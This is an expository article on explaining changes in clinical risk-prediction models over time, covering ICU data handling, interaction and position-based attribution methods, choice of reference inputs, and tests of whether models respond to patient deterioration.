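# Explaining clinical predictions by changes in a patient's state over time

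## Patient records as sequences, and what clinicians ask of an explanation

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient will die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or suffer some other harm within a stated time. Older bedside scores, such as the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, use only values from the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay. This limitation motivated the model in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) and many others like it. The newer models recompute the probability every hour, or every few minutes, as measurements arrive. The risk score is the probability that a model gives for one patient at one moment. The prediction change is the difference between a patient's risk scores at two times.

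Clinicians often care more about how a risk score has changed than about the score itself. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose sepsis risk is 50 percent. The patient is getting better if the risk was 90 percent earlier, but may be deteriorating badly if it was 10 percent. The doctor wants to know what happened in between, and getting that out of a neural network is harder than listing which inputs matter, partly because of the data.

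### Measurements, gaps and the lookback window

An intensive-care record begins as a long list of events, each with a time, a variable and a value. Vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation are recorded often, while laboratory tests are done only when somebody decides to draw blood. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, released hospital records in which most vital signs have a new value every hour and most laboratory tests only every day. Engineers lay out such a list as a table, with one row per time step and one column per variable, before putting it into a network. Reyna's team used hourly rows and kept the median when an hour had several heart rates. Most laboratory cells in such a table are empty, and a standard network cannot take empty cells as input.

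The usual fix is forward filling, which replaces a missing measurement with the patient's last recorded value. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, give a rule that amounts to

$$\hat{x}_t^d = \begin{cases} x_t^d & \text{if } m_t^d = 1 \\ x_{t'}^d & \text{if } m_t^d = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{x}_t^d$ is the value that the network receives for variable $d$ at time $t$, $x_t^d$ is the recorded value, $m_t^d$ is 1 if there is a real measurement and 0 if not, and $t'$ is the last time there was one. A column that runs 47, 49, blank, 40, blank, 43, 55 becomes 47, 49, 49, 40, 40, 43, 55. From the filled column alone, a network has no way to tell the second 49 from a fresh reading.

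That matters for prediction because the gaps carry information. Che and colleagues found in intensive-care data that how often a variable was missing correlated with death and with diagnosis, as one would expect if doctors order more tests for the patients who worry them. They gave the network the 0-or-1 marker and the time since the last real measurement, and let old values drift toward the average. The gaps also matter for explanation. A potassium result from 6 a.m. still appears in the noon row of a filled table, so an explanation can attribute a prediction to "potassium at noon" when nobody measured anything at noon. Kim and colleagues single this out as a fault of standard methods, though they illustrate it with a constructed case rather than real output.

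For each prediction, the model uses a fixed span of recent data called the lookback window. Kim and colleagues use a 48-hour window, with 32 variables in one dataset and 40 in another, so each risk score is computed from 1,536 or 1,920 cells. An hour later, the window adds the newest hour and drops the oldest, so consecutive windows share 47 of their 48 hourly rows.

Four public collections recur in this literature:

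- MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) present in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, covers 38,597 adult patients in critical care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with vital signs roughly every hour.
- MIMIC-IV continues it with admissions from 2008 to 2019, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, and by the count in *M3*, a paper on querying the database with language models, it had grown to 94,458 intensive-care stays by version 3.0.
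- HiRID holds more than 33,000 admissions to intensive care in Bern, with most vital signs recorded every two minutes, and Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, turned it into a standard set of prediction tasks.
- PhysioNet 2019 is the sepsis collection from Reyna and colleagues, with 40 variables for 40,336 patients in its public part and a prediction to make for every hour.

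### Two kinds of network

*Machine Learning-Based Systems for the Anticipation of Adverse Events*, a 2022 review of prediction after heart surgery in children, gives a clinical reason for using a network that takes in a sequence: how fast oxygen saturation is falling is more useful to a clinician than the fact that it is low now. A model that takes only the current row cannot use that speed unless an engineer computes it beforehand.

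A recurrent network works through the window one row at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each row to the next. The most common kind in this field is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its state follows the rule $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content from the current row and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ have values between 0 and 1 that set how much old state to keep and how much new content to add. The network computes them from the current row and its own previous output, so the weight of an early lactate result depends on everything that came after it, and often on what came before. A last layer turns the final state into a risk score. Cosgriff and Celi (2020), in *Exploiting temporal relationships in the prediction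 of mortality*, discuss a Danish LSTM that gave hourly predictions of death within 90 days. As the stay went on, its accuracy improved and the relative importance of its inputs shifted. They thought the picture of those shifts was perhaps the most interesting part of the work, but they doubted that a 90-day forecast would change what a team does near discharge.

The Transformer, a design from 2017, has no running state. For each position in the sequence, it computes how well that position matches every other one, turns the matches into attention weights (positive numbers that add up to 1), and uses those weights to average the positions' contents. Further layers repeat this on positions that already hold a mixture of others. An attention weight is therefore a learned number that sets how much the model draws on one position when it forms its output. These weights can seem to explain the output,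 and RETAIN, a 2016 model for health records, is built on that idea.

Neither design is much more accurate than the other. Yèche and colleagues compared them on HiRID at predicting death from the first 24 hours of a stay. They measured area under the precision-recall curve (out of 100), which is higher when a model ranks the patients who die above the rest. The Transformer scored 61.0 and the LSTM 60.0. A set of boosted decision trees scored 62.6 after the team added four summaries of each variable's history: the minimum, the maximum, the mean and how often it was measured. On this task at least, a hospital would not have gained accuracy by giving up a simpler model.

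### Attribution, faithfulness, and the patient behind the model

Most explanations of such networks are attributions. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, define an attribution method as one that assigns each input feature a contribution to a chosen output. For a patient record, this means measuring how much each measurement at each time contributed to a prediction or to a change in one. Software usually shows these numbers as a heat map over the table, with one color for cells that raised the predicted risk and another for cells that lowered it. The definition doesn't specify what "contributed" means, and the methods differ mostly in how they define it.

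Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map rigged to highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this map because silly-looking explanations would alert them to bad answers, yet the map has nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model. For example, a heat map that highlights falling blood pressure before a cardiac-arrest alarm looks right to any intensive-care doctor, and it would look just as right if the network had actually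 relied on how often nurses measured the pressure.

They also think strict faithfulness is impossible, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They ask for a measure of how faithful a method is, so that researchers can say it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains the model, not the patient. A model's predictions can reflect what clinicians do as well as the patient's condition. In PhysioNet 2019, the labels can date the onset of sepsis to the first antibiotics or blood cultures, so a model trained on them partly predicts when a doctor will suspect sepsis. The HiRID label for circulatory failure also depends partly on treatment, because a patient with raised lactate qualifies if blood pressure is low or if the patient is receiving any drug that supports it. Reyna and colleagues report that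 algorithms which had learned one hospital system's data-collection behavior did especially poorly on records from a system they had not trained on. A faithful explanation of such an algorithm would point to the timing of a blood test, which would be useful to an engineer, but a doctor could easily misread it as physiology. An attribution to falling blood pressure also does not establish that raising the pressure would help.

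### Ten interviews in Toronto

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto what they want from an explanation. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. Half were senior and half were residents. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and discussed a hypothetical tool. The intensive-care clinicians considered a model that updates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and raises an alarm for someone they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians considered a triage model that puts a patient who seems well into a high-risk category.

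The clinicians mostly saw explanation as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues in light of the model's output. They did not expect perfect accuracy and could accept a model that fell short if the reason was clear. Tonekaboni and colleagues drew five classes of explanation from the interviews.

- Feature importance: which variables drove the prediction, for this patient and across patients. Clinicians wanted this to compare the model with their own judgment, above all when the two disagreed.
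- Instance-level explanation: similar patients from the past. The clinicians saw a use for this in diagnosis but not under time pressure, and they pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it by very different routes.
- Uncertainty: how confident the model is in this prediction. Some suggested showing only confident ones, since needless alarms already wear staff down.
- Temporal explanation: the part of the patient's course over time that drove the prediction.
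- Transparent design: a model whose workings resemble clinical reasoning, such as a decision tree. One senior intensive-care clinician wanted the equation and its weights, but thought that too much detail would not help.

According to the paper, clinicians in units such as intensive care want temporal explanations to show "the change of state that has resulted in a certain prediction". The researchers add two points of their own. First, explaining such predictions requires analyzing higher-order temporal dependencies, which are parts of a prediction that depend jointly on several measurements, often from different times, and can't be split into a separate effect for each. For example, a fall in blood pressure might raise the score only if lactate had risen beforehand, so the increase can't be attributed to either measurement alone. Second, they doubt attention, which most existing temporal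 explanations relied on, because earlier work had found its explanations inconsistent.

Tonekaboni and colleagues define consistency in two parts. When the model's prediction changes, the explanation should change discernibly too. Explanations should also vary only with clinically relevant differences, not with incidental choices in the model's design. The first part is fairly easy to satisfy in theory, because attributions that always add up to the score must change when the score does. The second is more contentious. If a team trains the same network twice from different random starting points and gets the same risk scores but different heat maps, the explanation fails by this definition. But the two networks may have arrived at their scores in different ways, in which case a faithful method ought to return different maps. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that would rule this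 out, which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They say that tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, but they do not defend it.

The study is a weak basis for design decisions, and Tonekaboni and colleagues call it an exploratory pilot. The ten clinicians were a convenience sample, interviewed at one children's hospital and already familiar with machine-learning tools. None of them used a working tool. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that by the end the interviews were producing no new themes about explainability, which is some reassurance that the list is broad enough but doesn't show how much any item on it matters. Several of the items also came from the interviewers, whose guide included direct questions about whether it would help to see the model's confidence, similar patients, the top measurements, or the part of the patient's history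 that had most influenced the decision. The paper doesn't report how many clinicians wanted temporal explanations, and none of the questions it lists is about a change between two risk scores.

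## Why a change cannot be read from single measurements

Tonekaboni and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had tried to define temporal explanations formally. The basic difficulty is that an attribution gives one number per cell of the table, while a change involves at least two cells. A set of such numbers can still describe what the model computed in some cases, but not in all.

### First-order and higher-order dependencies

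A model has only first-order dependencies if its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each measurement:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The separate functions can be curved or have jumps. For example, a rule that adds 0.2 to the risk once lactate passes 4 mmol/L is still first-order, because it adds 0.2 whatever the other readings are.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define the opposite case. A set of measurements $\mathcal{I}$ interacts if $f$ cannot be written as a sum of pieces that each leave out one member of the set:

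$$f(x) \neq \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} f_i(x_{\setminus \{i\}})$$

A joint dependency on two measurements is second-order, a joint dependency on three is third-order, and so on. If three measurements interact, so does every pair among them. The higher-order temporal dependencies that Tonekaboni and colleagues had in mind are interactions of this kind.

Whether two measurements interact also depends on the scale of the output. Most risk models add up evidence and then convert the total into a probability with a nonlinear function, which creates interactions by itself. Suppose two changes each multiply a patient's odds of death by 3.67. The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.29 with one change and to 0.60 with both, so the second change adds more than the first even though the model only added up evidence. For classifiers, Tsang and colleagues avoid this by analyzing the total before the conversion. But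 clinicians see the probability and usually want that explained.

### Four things that "change" can mean

The simplest change is a difference between two readings. If a model's predicted risk rises in proportion to how far blood pressure has fallen, its formula adds a first-order term for the earlier pressure and subtracts one for the current pressure.

A trend uses more readings but can still be first-order. The usual straight-line fit through five hourly readings multiplies them by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and adds the results to get the slope. The middle reading has no effect on the slope, however low it is. The trend becomes higher-order once the model applies a threshold to it, for example by raising the risk only when pressure falls faster than 5 mmHg an hour, because a reading's effect on the risk then depends on the other readings.

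A combination of events is inherently higher-order if the events' joint effect on the model's prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Delayed effects are harder to classify. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) gives the example of a sudden drop in blood pressure that makes a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) necessary. The drug then affects heart rate and organ function within hours. The drop's effect on a model's prediction is first-order if the drop has a fixed weight, but not if the weight depends on whether the drug followed. A model might also use only the heart rate at the end of this chain. A faithful attribution would then assign zero to the drop, even though it started the chain.

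### An invented model of pressure and lactate

A small example makes the problem concrete. The model below is invented, and no hospital uses it:

$$\text{risk} = 0.10 + 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.40ab$$

$$a = \frac{\text{earlier pressure} - \text{current pressure}}{20}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{current lactate} - \text{earlier lactate}}{2}$$

The patient's blood pressure falls from 85 to 65 mmHg and lactate rises from 2 to 4 mmol/L. Both $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 1, and the risk score goes from 0.10 to 0.60. (The formula makes sense only for values of $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. If pressure rose by 20 while lactate rose by 2, it would give a risk of −0.30.)

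| | Lactate still 2 | Lactate up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure still 85 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pressure down to 65 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

How much of the 0.50 rise in risk we attribute to the fall in pressure depends on which state we start from. If we start from the patient's real record and undo the fall, the risk drops by 0.45, from 0.60 to 0.15. Undoing the rise in lactate instead also lowers it by 0.45, so the two effects total 0.90, more than the whole rise. If we start from the earlier, stable state, either change alone adds 0.05. These effects total 0.10, which leaves most of the rise unexplained.

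Both calculations are correct, but they differ in how they count the 0.40 increase in risk that appears only when both changes are present. Undoing each change in turn counts it twice, while adding each change alone leaves it out. Because the increase depends on both changes, any method that reports one number per measurement must have a rule for dividing it. The standard methods of integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each change half. The squashing described above can't account for the 0.40, because two changes that each raise the risk from 0.10 to 0.15 would together raise it only to about 0.22 if their evidence added up.

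The earlier readings cause a separate problem. Suppose someone leaves the current pressure at 65 and changes the earlier one from 85 to 65. There is now no fall, so $a$ is 0 and the risk is again 0.15. By this test, the earlier pressure matters exactly as much as the current one, so a heat map would mark a normal reading from hours ago as strongly as the low reading now. The model does use the normal reading, since without it 65 could just be this patient's usual pressure, but a doctor could reasonably take the marking for a fault in the software.

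This second problem arises even without an interaction. If the model had only the pressure term, it would be

$$\text{risk} = 0.10 + 0.0025 \times \text{earlier pressure} - 0.0025 \times \text{current pressure}$$

An attribution also needs a reference input, a record to compare with the real one. With a reference of zero for both pressures, the earlier reading contributes +0.2125 and the current one −0.1625. Their sum, 0.05, is correct, but a doctor who looked only at the current reading's contribution would conclude that a pressure of 65 had made the patient safer. With a reference of 85 for both, the contributions are 0 and +0.05, which are much easier to interpret. Each number alone is misleading or depends on the reference, so the solution is to add the two contributions and report one number for the fall.

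Adding up the cells within each variable doesn't work for the $ab$ term, because the 0.40 must still be divided between pressure and lactate. In the original readings, the term expands into four products of one pressure and one lactate, and two of those products combine readings from different times. The term is second-order however the cells within each variable are grouped.

### Naming the combination: ArchDetect

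One way out is to report the pair itself. ArchDetect, the interaction detector that Tsang and colleagues introduced, does this with the four numbers in the table above. It switches each of two measurements between its real value and its reference value, runs the model on all four versions, and computes

$$\delta = [f(\text{both real}) - f(\text{only second real})] - [f(\text{only first real}) - f(\text{neither real})]$$

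For pressure and lactate, this gives (0.60 − 0.15) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.40. The result would be zero if the two effects simply added up. ArchDetect divides the result by the size of the two changes, squares it, and ranks the pairs by the squared value.

With more than two measurements, the cells outside the tested pair also need values, and the strength of the interaction can depend on them. A thorough check would try every mix of real and reference values. ArchDetect tries only two settings, all real and all reference, and averages the results. This assumes that mixing real and reference values creates no higher-order interactions of its own. The assumption is reasonable in the text example behind it, where the reference is a blank token with no meaning. It seems less reasonable for patients, because a normal blood pressure is informative and a model may well respond to it.

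ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. If pressure interacts with lactate, and lactate with heart rate, the three become one set. A companion formula, ArchAttribute, scores a set by inserting its real values into the reference record and measuring how much the output changes. The pressure and lactate changes together get the full 0.50, so the explanation can be one line: pressure fell while lactate rose, and the risk went up by 0.50.

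Tsang and colleagues have a good reason to report this number instead of the 0.40. In their example, a review contains "bad" and "awful". The second word adds less once the first is there, so the interaction term is positive even though the two words together are plainly negative. Someone who saw only the interaction term would get the direction wrong.

On four artificial functions with 40 inputs, ArchDetect ranked all the interacting pairs above the rest, while the rival methods did little better than chance on three of the four. The team had designed those three functions around the settings that ArchDetect examines, so part of its advantage comes from the test design. On movie reviews, ArchAttribute's scores for phrases correlated at 0.84 with human sentiment labels, against 0.79 for the next-best method. Agreement with human labels shows that the scores are plausible to people, but doesn't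 establish that they reflect how the model makes its predictions.

The 2022 test of ArchDetect on MIMIC-IV covered 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 variables over the first 24 hours, and five networks that predicted death in hospital. For each explanation method, the researchers replaced the cells it ranked highest with average values, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Replacing ArchDetect's highest-ranked cells reduced accuracy the most overall, which is evidence that it had found the cells that mattered. Its top 50 for at least one network also included 26 of the 37 variables used in established severity scores.

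The MIMIC-IV result supports ArchDetect as a way to rank measurements, but it does not show how well ArchDetect finds interactions in patient records. The researchers ran it only on single cells of the record, because their removal test was meant for single cells. That version inserts one real value into a reference record and squares the resulting change in output per unit of input. For the invented patient, with the stable readings as the reference, it would register the 0.05 from pressure and the 0.05 from lactate, but not the 0.40.

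Li and Padman score pairs of measurements across time on MIMIC-IV, using a purpose-built network. Their influence score is the product of the earlier measurement's contribution, the attention weight that links the two times, and the later measurement's contribution. The network predicts well, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives) of 0.950, against 0.948 for a comparable Transformer. But the product is nonzero whenever all three factors are nonzero, even in a model that merely adds the two effects. A high score can suggest a path from the drop in pressure to the heart rate, but it doesn't establish that the model treats them jointly.

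### Naming the trajectory: level and slope

Another approach is to explain a prediction by the shape of a variable's history. Shao, Zamrini and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Explainable AI Method to Assess Associations between Temporal Patterns*, do this for the Hybrid Value-Aware Transformer, a network that takes in medical codes and the numbers attached to them. For each variable, they define a temporal mean (its overall level) and a temporal slope (how fast it changes). They alter the original values to change either the mean or the slope, and record how the predicted risk responds. For instance, adding the same amount to every reading raises the mean without changing the slope.

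This handles the earlier-pressure problem well. In the invented model, lowering both pressures by 10 leaves the risk at 0.60, while flattening them to 75 and 75 lowers it to 0.15. The explanation would correctly be that the fall mattered and the level didn't, and it wouldn't highlight a normal reading that someone then has to make sense of. It doesn't solve the problem of explaining pressure and lactate together. Flattening lactate would also lower the risk by 0.45, so the effects of the two slopes would again add up to 0.90, although the risk rose by only 0.50.

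Shao and colleagues applied the method to cardiorespiratory fitness in a retrospective comparison of people with and without dementia. Each extra unit of overall fitness was associated with a 5 percent lower risk of dementia, and each extra unit in its rate of change with a 1 percent lower risk. These percentages don't show that level matters five times as much as trend, because a unit of fitness and a unit of change in fitness are different quantities. Both are also associations that a network learned from past records, so they don't establish that getting fitter prevents dementia.

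The effect of the slope roughly followed two straight lines, one for people whose fitness was declining and another for people whose fitness was improving. This bend makes the readings interact, because how much one fitness test counts depends on whether the others place the patient in the declining or the improving group. Fixed weights for each test could not reproduce this effect, but the slope captures it in one number.

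### Separating a measurement from its position

Timing can matter even when no value changes. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, introduces Positional Explanation, which splits each attribution between a measurement's content and its position in the sequence. The paper applies the method to GPT-2 and Mamba, two general-purpose sequence models further trained to predict sepsis on records from PhysioNet and MC-MED, an emergency department dataset. It reports that the method scored higher on faithfulness than existing techniques and revealed temporal patterns they missed. *Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation* develops the idea into a "what" score and a "when" score, adds the medical language model MedGemma, and reports better agreement with clinical expertise. It also finds that standard attributions can hide a model's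 bias toward certain positions.

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar split mathematically. The method shuffles the order of events in a record, hides some of them, and measures what each event contributes at each possible position. An event's value importance is its average contribution over all positions. Its position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to those contributions from early positions to late ones.

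A toy game shows why an explanation method needs to account for changes in order. A hat is worth 3 points if it comes after the bag, and gloves count only as a pair. A player draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. The sequence is worth nothing, and ordinary Shapley values give every item zero. The hats would have been worth 9 points if the bag had come first, but a method that keeps the order fixed can't detect that.

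Hill and colleagues also describe a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital at least three days. A standard Shapley method gave a bedside glucose test a high score. *OrdShap* attributed most of that importance to the test's position, with a later test pointing to a longer stay. This fits with bedside glucose being a common test that indicates little about how ill someone is. A doctor who saw only the first score might have looked for a problem with the patient's blood sugar.

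The team tested the position scores on 200 samples for each of several models, including models that predict death and length of stay on MIMIC-III and eICU, another intensive-care dataset. On the hospital models, moving events earlier or later as the scores indicated generally raised the probability of the original prediction, while moving them according to other methods' scores had no effect or lowered it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the other scores were not designed to indicate where an event should go. The advantage on value importance was small (0.862 against 0.859 for the runner-up in one test on MIMIC-III deaths).

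Shuffling also creates records that could never occur, such as one where a drug is given before the test that prompted it. The model's output may mean little for an altered record unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). Hill and colleagues offer a variant that keeps some subsequences fixed, which should help where events must follow a certain order for medical reasons.

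Position scores don't replace interaction scores, either. A "when" score for lactate can show that a late rise matters more than an early one, but it still belongs to lactate alone and doesn't divide the 0.40 that lactate shares with blood pressure.

### Why nobody lists every interaction

In principle, a complete explanation could list every interaction and its size. For the 1,536-cell window of Kim and colleagues, the list would include about 1.2 million pairs, 603 million triples and 231 billion sets of four. The number of all possible sets has 463 digits.

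ArchDetect considers only pairs of cells and reuses many of its model runs, but would still need about 2.4 million runs to explain one risk score for one patient, and the score changes an hour later. Testing even one pair in every possible setting of the other cells is infeasible. Accounting for the order of events adds more computation. The exact form of OrdShap needs every subset combined with every ordering, which is 3.7 billion combinations for a record of just ten events, so Hill and colleagues estimate it from random samples.

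Faster computers would make it easier to score every pair, but no clinician could use a million scores at the bedside. Tsang and colleagues display only the sets that come from the top three or five pairs, and *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the top five when it applies their method for comparison. With a limit of five, the explanation omits the sixth-ranked interaction, however large it is.

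Grouping cells before testing them takes less computation. Dividing the window into four 12-hour blocks for each of the 32 variables gives 128 groups and 8,128 pairs, which is manageable. Some of this grouping loses very little information, because a laboratory test done once a day has about two real results in the window and forward-filled copies in most of the other rows. However, any interaction between cells in the same block is absorbed into the block's total, so the choice of blocks partly determines which changes the explanation can contain.

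Another option is to restrict the model. *SepsisLens* (2026) describes a sepsis predictor that keeps the variables separate until it composes the risk, so the risk can be broken down by variable without a separate explanation method. How well this works for combined changes depends on how such a model composes the risk. A model that only added one term per variable would be easy to explain but could not represent the invented patient's 0.40.

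## Choosing the change to explain

The choices an analyst makes before running any attribution method can reverse an explanation. The analyst has to choose which two times to compare, which outcome to follow, what reference input to use, and whether measurements from before the earlier time can receive credit.

In an invented model, a patient's risk is 0.10 times their lactate in mmol/L, so a patient with a lactate of 5 has a risk of 50 percent. With a normal lactate of 1 as the reference, an ordinary attribution gives lactate a contribution of +0.40, whether the patient's lactate that morning was 1 (a risk of 10 percent) or 9 (a risk of 90 percent). But the change in lactate since the morning raised the risk by 0.40 in the first case and lowered it by 0.40 in the second. A heat map that marks lactate as harmful therefore doesn't help a doctor understand why the second patient improved.

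### Checking that the score responds to deterioration

Explaining a change in a risk score is useful only if the score moves when patients get worse. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) found that it often doesn't. The study tested models trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The researchers altered the records of survivors with healthy vital signs so that the patients looked dangerously ill. In most cases, they held one, two or six vital signs at critically high or low levels for the whole 48 hours.

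They also made 12 records in which the patient deteriorates over time by repeatedly adjusting a healthy record in the direction that most increased the LSTM's prediction error. For a survivor, this means raising the predicted risk of death. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 should count as high risk.

The table shows how many of the high-risk cases each model flagged. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

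| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a critical level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs at critical levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign worsening over time | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs worsening over time | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the deteriorating records, that makes 16 of 36 possible detections, or 44 percent. The LSTM did best on them, but its average risk for the cases it detected was 0.22 or 0.23, which barely reached the alert threshold of 0.22. The researchers built these records by pushing the LSTM toward its own threshold, so its lead over the other models means little.

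With six vital signs critically high, the logistic regression wrongly gave a lower risk than for the healthy original in every case. A Transformer responded better than the LSTM overall but missed critically low breathing rates and critically high temperatures.

These figures don't show how often the models would miss a real patient. Nearly all of the 177,507 test cases came from five patients' records, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. A patient with one vital sign stuck at an extreme for two days and everything else healthy would also be very unusual. On one measure of distance from the training data, the cases with several altered vital signs scored 33.4, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test data. Pias and colleagues accept that this partly explains the poor results, but argue that such patients could turn up in a real hospital, which is a good reason to run the test. But results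 from altered records are not enough to support the claim, quoted in Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), that most of the models "cannot recognize critical health events".

Even so, the weak responses are a problem for explanation. For example, the channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed with glucose, so a faithful attribution would give a dangerous glucose level almost no weight. A doctor could take that to mean the level is safe.

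Simpler checks need only one rule about which way a prediction should move. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tests whether an organ-transplant model ever predicts better survival after a patient gets cancer. The model did so for a considerable number of the 1,000 patients, which is possible because the system uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses the rule that raising resting blood pressure should not lower the predicted risk of heart disease. Its pilot had only 61 test cases, and the rule may not hold for every group of patients.

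### The two times and the outcome

The most useful earlier time is usually the last time a clinician reviewed the patient. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) assumed that a clinician finishes rounds 12 hours after admission. They compared the predicted risk of dying during the hospital stay at that point with the risk every two hours until 24 hours after admission. The system raised an alert if the risk had grown by a factor of at least 1.5 and had reached at least 20 percent. A patient now at 50 percent would therefore trigger an alert if the earlier risk was 10 percent, but not if it was 90 percent. The team studied only patients with at least 40 new events, since a doctor could read a shorter list directly.

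Kim and colleagues mostly compare consecutive time steps, and so does *DeltaSHAP*, a related method based on Shapley values. A short interval shows more precisely when the risk changed, but the explanation may then describe noise. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) compares heat maps for moments five minutes apart, using a model that predicts circulatory failure on HiRID. The maps from gradient, Shapley and removal methods changed sharply between those moments, although Yadav and Subbian expected little change in a patient's condition over five minutes. However, they looked at only two patients, both already in circulatory failure at the time. The model's task was to predict failure in patients who did not have it yet, so the maps might be steadier for those patients.

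The interval can also be too long. Kim and colleagues require it to be shorter than the lookback window, so that the two windows share some data. With a 48-hour window and hourly rows, the two times can be at most 47 hours apart.

The outcome needs a precise definition because the period it covers can change with the time of the prediction. In Kim and colleagues' MIMIC-III task, the outcome is death within the next 24 hours, so the scores at 8 a.m. and noon refer to different 24-hour periods. Hardt and colleagues use death during the hospital stay, which is the same event at both times. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) draws a similar distinction for failures of wind turbine brake pads. Wang trained a separate model for each distance into the future, so when the predictions for one fixed date change, part of the change can come from switching models rather than from new data.

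By default, Kim and colleagues explain the outcome whose probability rose the most. If the only outcomes are sepsis and no sepsis, a fall in sepsis risk from 90 to 50 percent is explained as a rise in the probability of no sepsis from 10 to 50 percent. The display would have to make clear that a positive number in that explanation counts toward no sepsis.

### The reference input

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how strongly attributions can depend on the reference, using the formula $f = x_1 x_2$ and an input where both variables are 1. If both variables are 0 in the reference, integrated gradients attributes ½ to each. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0 in the reference, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The model, the prediction and the total to be explained are the same in both cases.

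The invented model of pressure and lactate behaves similarly. If the earlier state is the stable one, the standard methods attribute 0.25 of the 0.50 rise in risk to pressure and 0.25 to lactate. If the earlier state is instead the last review, when pressure had already fallen and the risk was 0.15, the whole later rise of 0.45 is due to lactate. Both explanations are correct, for doctors who last saw the patient at different times.

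The patient's own earlier state is therefore the obvious reference for a change over time. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), a general framework for attributing changes, likewise treats the previous period as the natural baseline for month-on-month comparisons. The framework also allows a distribution of reference values when a single one would be noisy or arbitrary. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) acknowledges that sometimes there is no compelling choice.

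Hardt and colleagues turn the earlier state into a reference by carrying its values forward. Suppose a patient's temperature is 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9°F at noon, 1, 2 and 3 p.m. The reference for explaining a change between 1:30 and 3 p.m. is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1°F. It describes a patient who had the same tests at the same times, but whose results stopped changing at 1:30.

Keeping the test times fixed prevents a temperature from getting credit merely because somebody measured it. But the attributions usually don't add up to the prediction change, because the model's score for this reference differs from its score at 1:30. Extra tests and the passage of time can change the predicted risk by themselves.

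### Restricting credit to new information

Hardt and colleagues' simplest approach is time restriction. They explain the later score in the usual way, then set the attribution of everything measured up to the last review to zero. This limits the explanation to recent measurements, but a heart rate that has been high for two days still receives attribution if a nurse has measured it again since the review. Time restriction also leaves out old measurements that are needed to interpret new ones. In the pressure and lactate model, a pressure reading of 65 raises the risk only because an earlier reading was 85, but the restricted explanation omits the 85.

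Time differencing deals with the constantly high heart rate by comparing each new result with earlier results of the same test:

$$a_t^{t_0 \to t_1} = a_t - \max_{t' \le t_0} a_{t'}$$

Here $t_0$ is the time of the last review, $t_1$ is the time of the later score, $a_t$ is the weight of a result that arrived between them, and the maximum is over the same test's results up to the review. An unchanged heart rate scores at most zero. Hardt and colleagues applied this to the odds ratio and the Rothman index, two statistics calculated from past patients that measure how strongly a range of values is associated with death.

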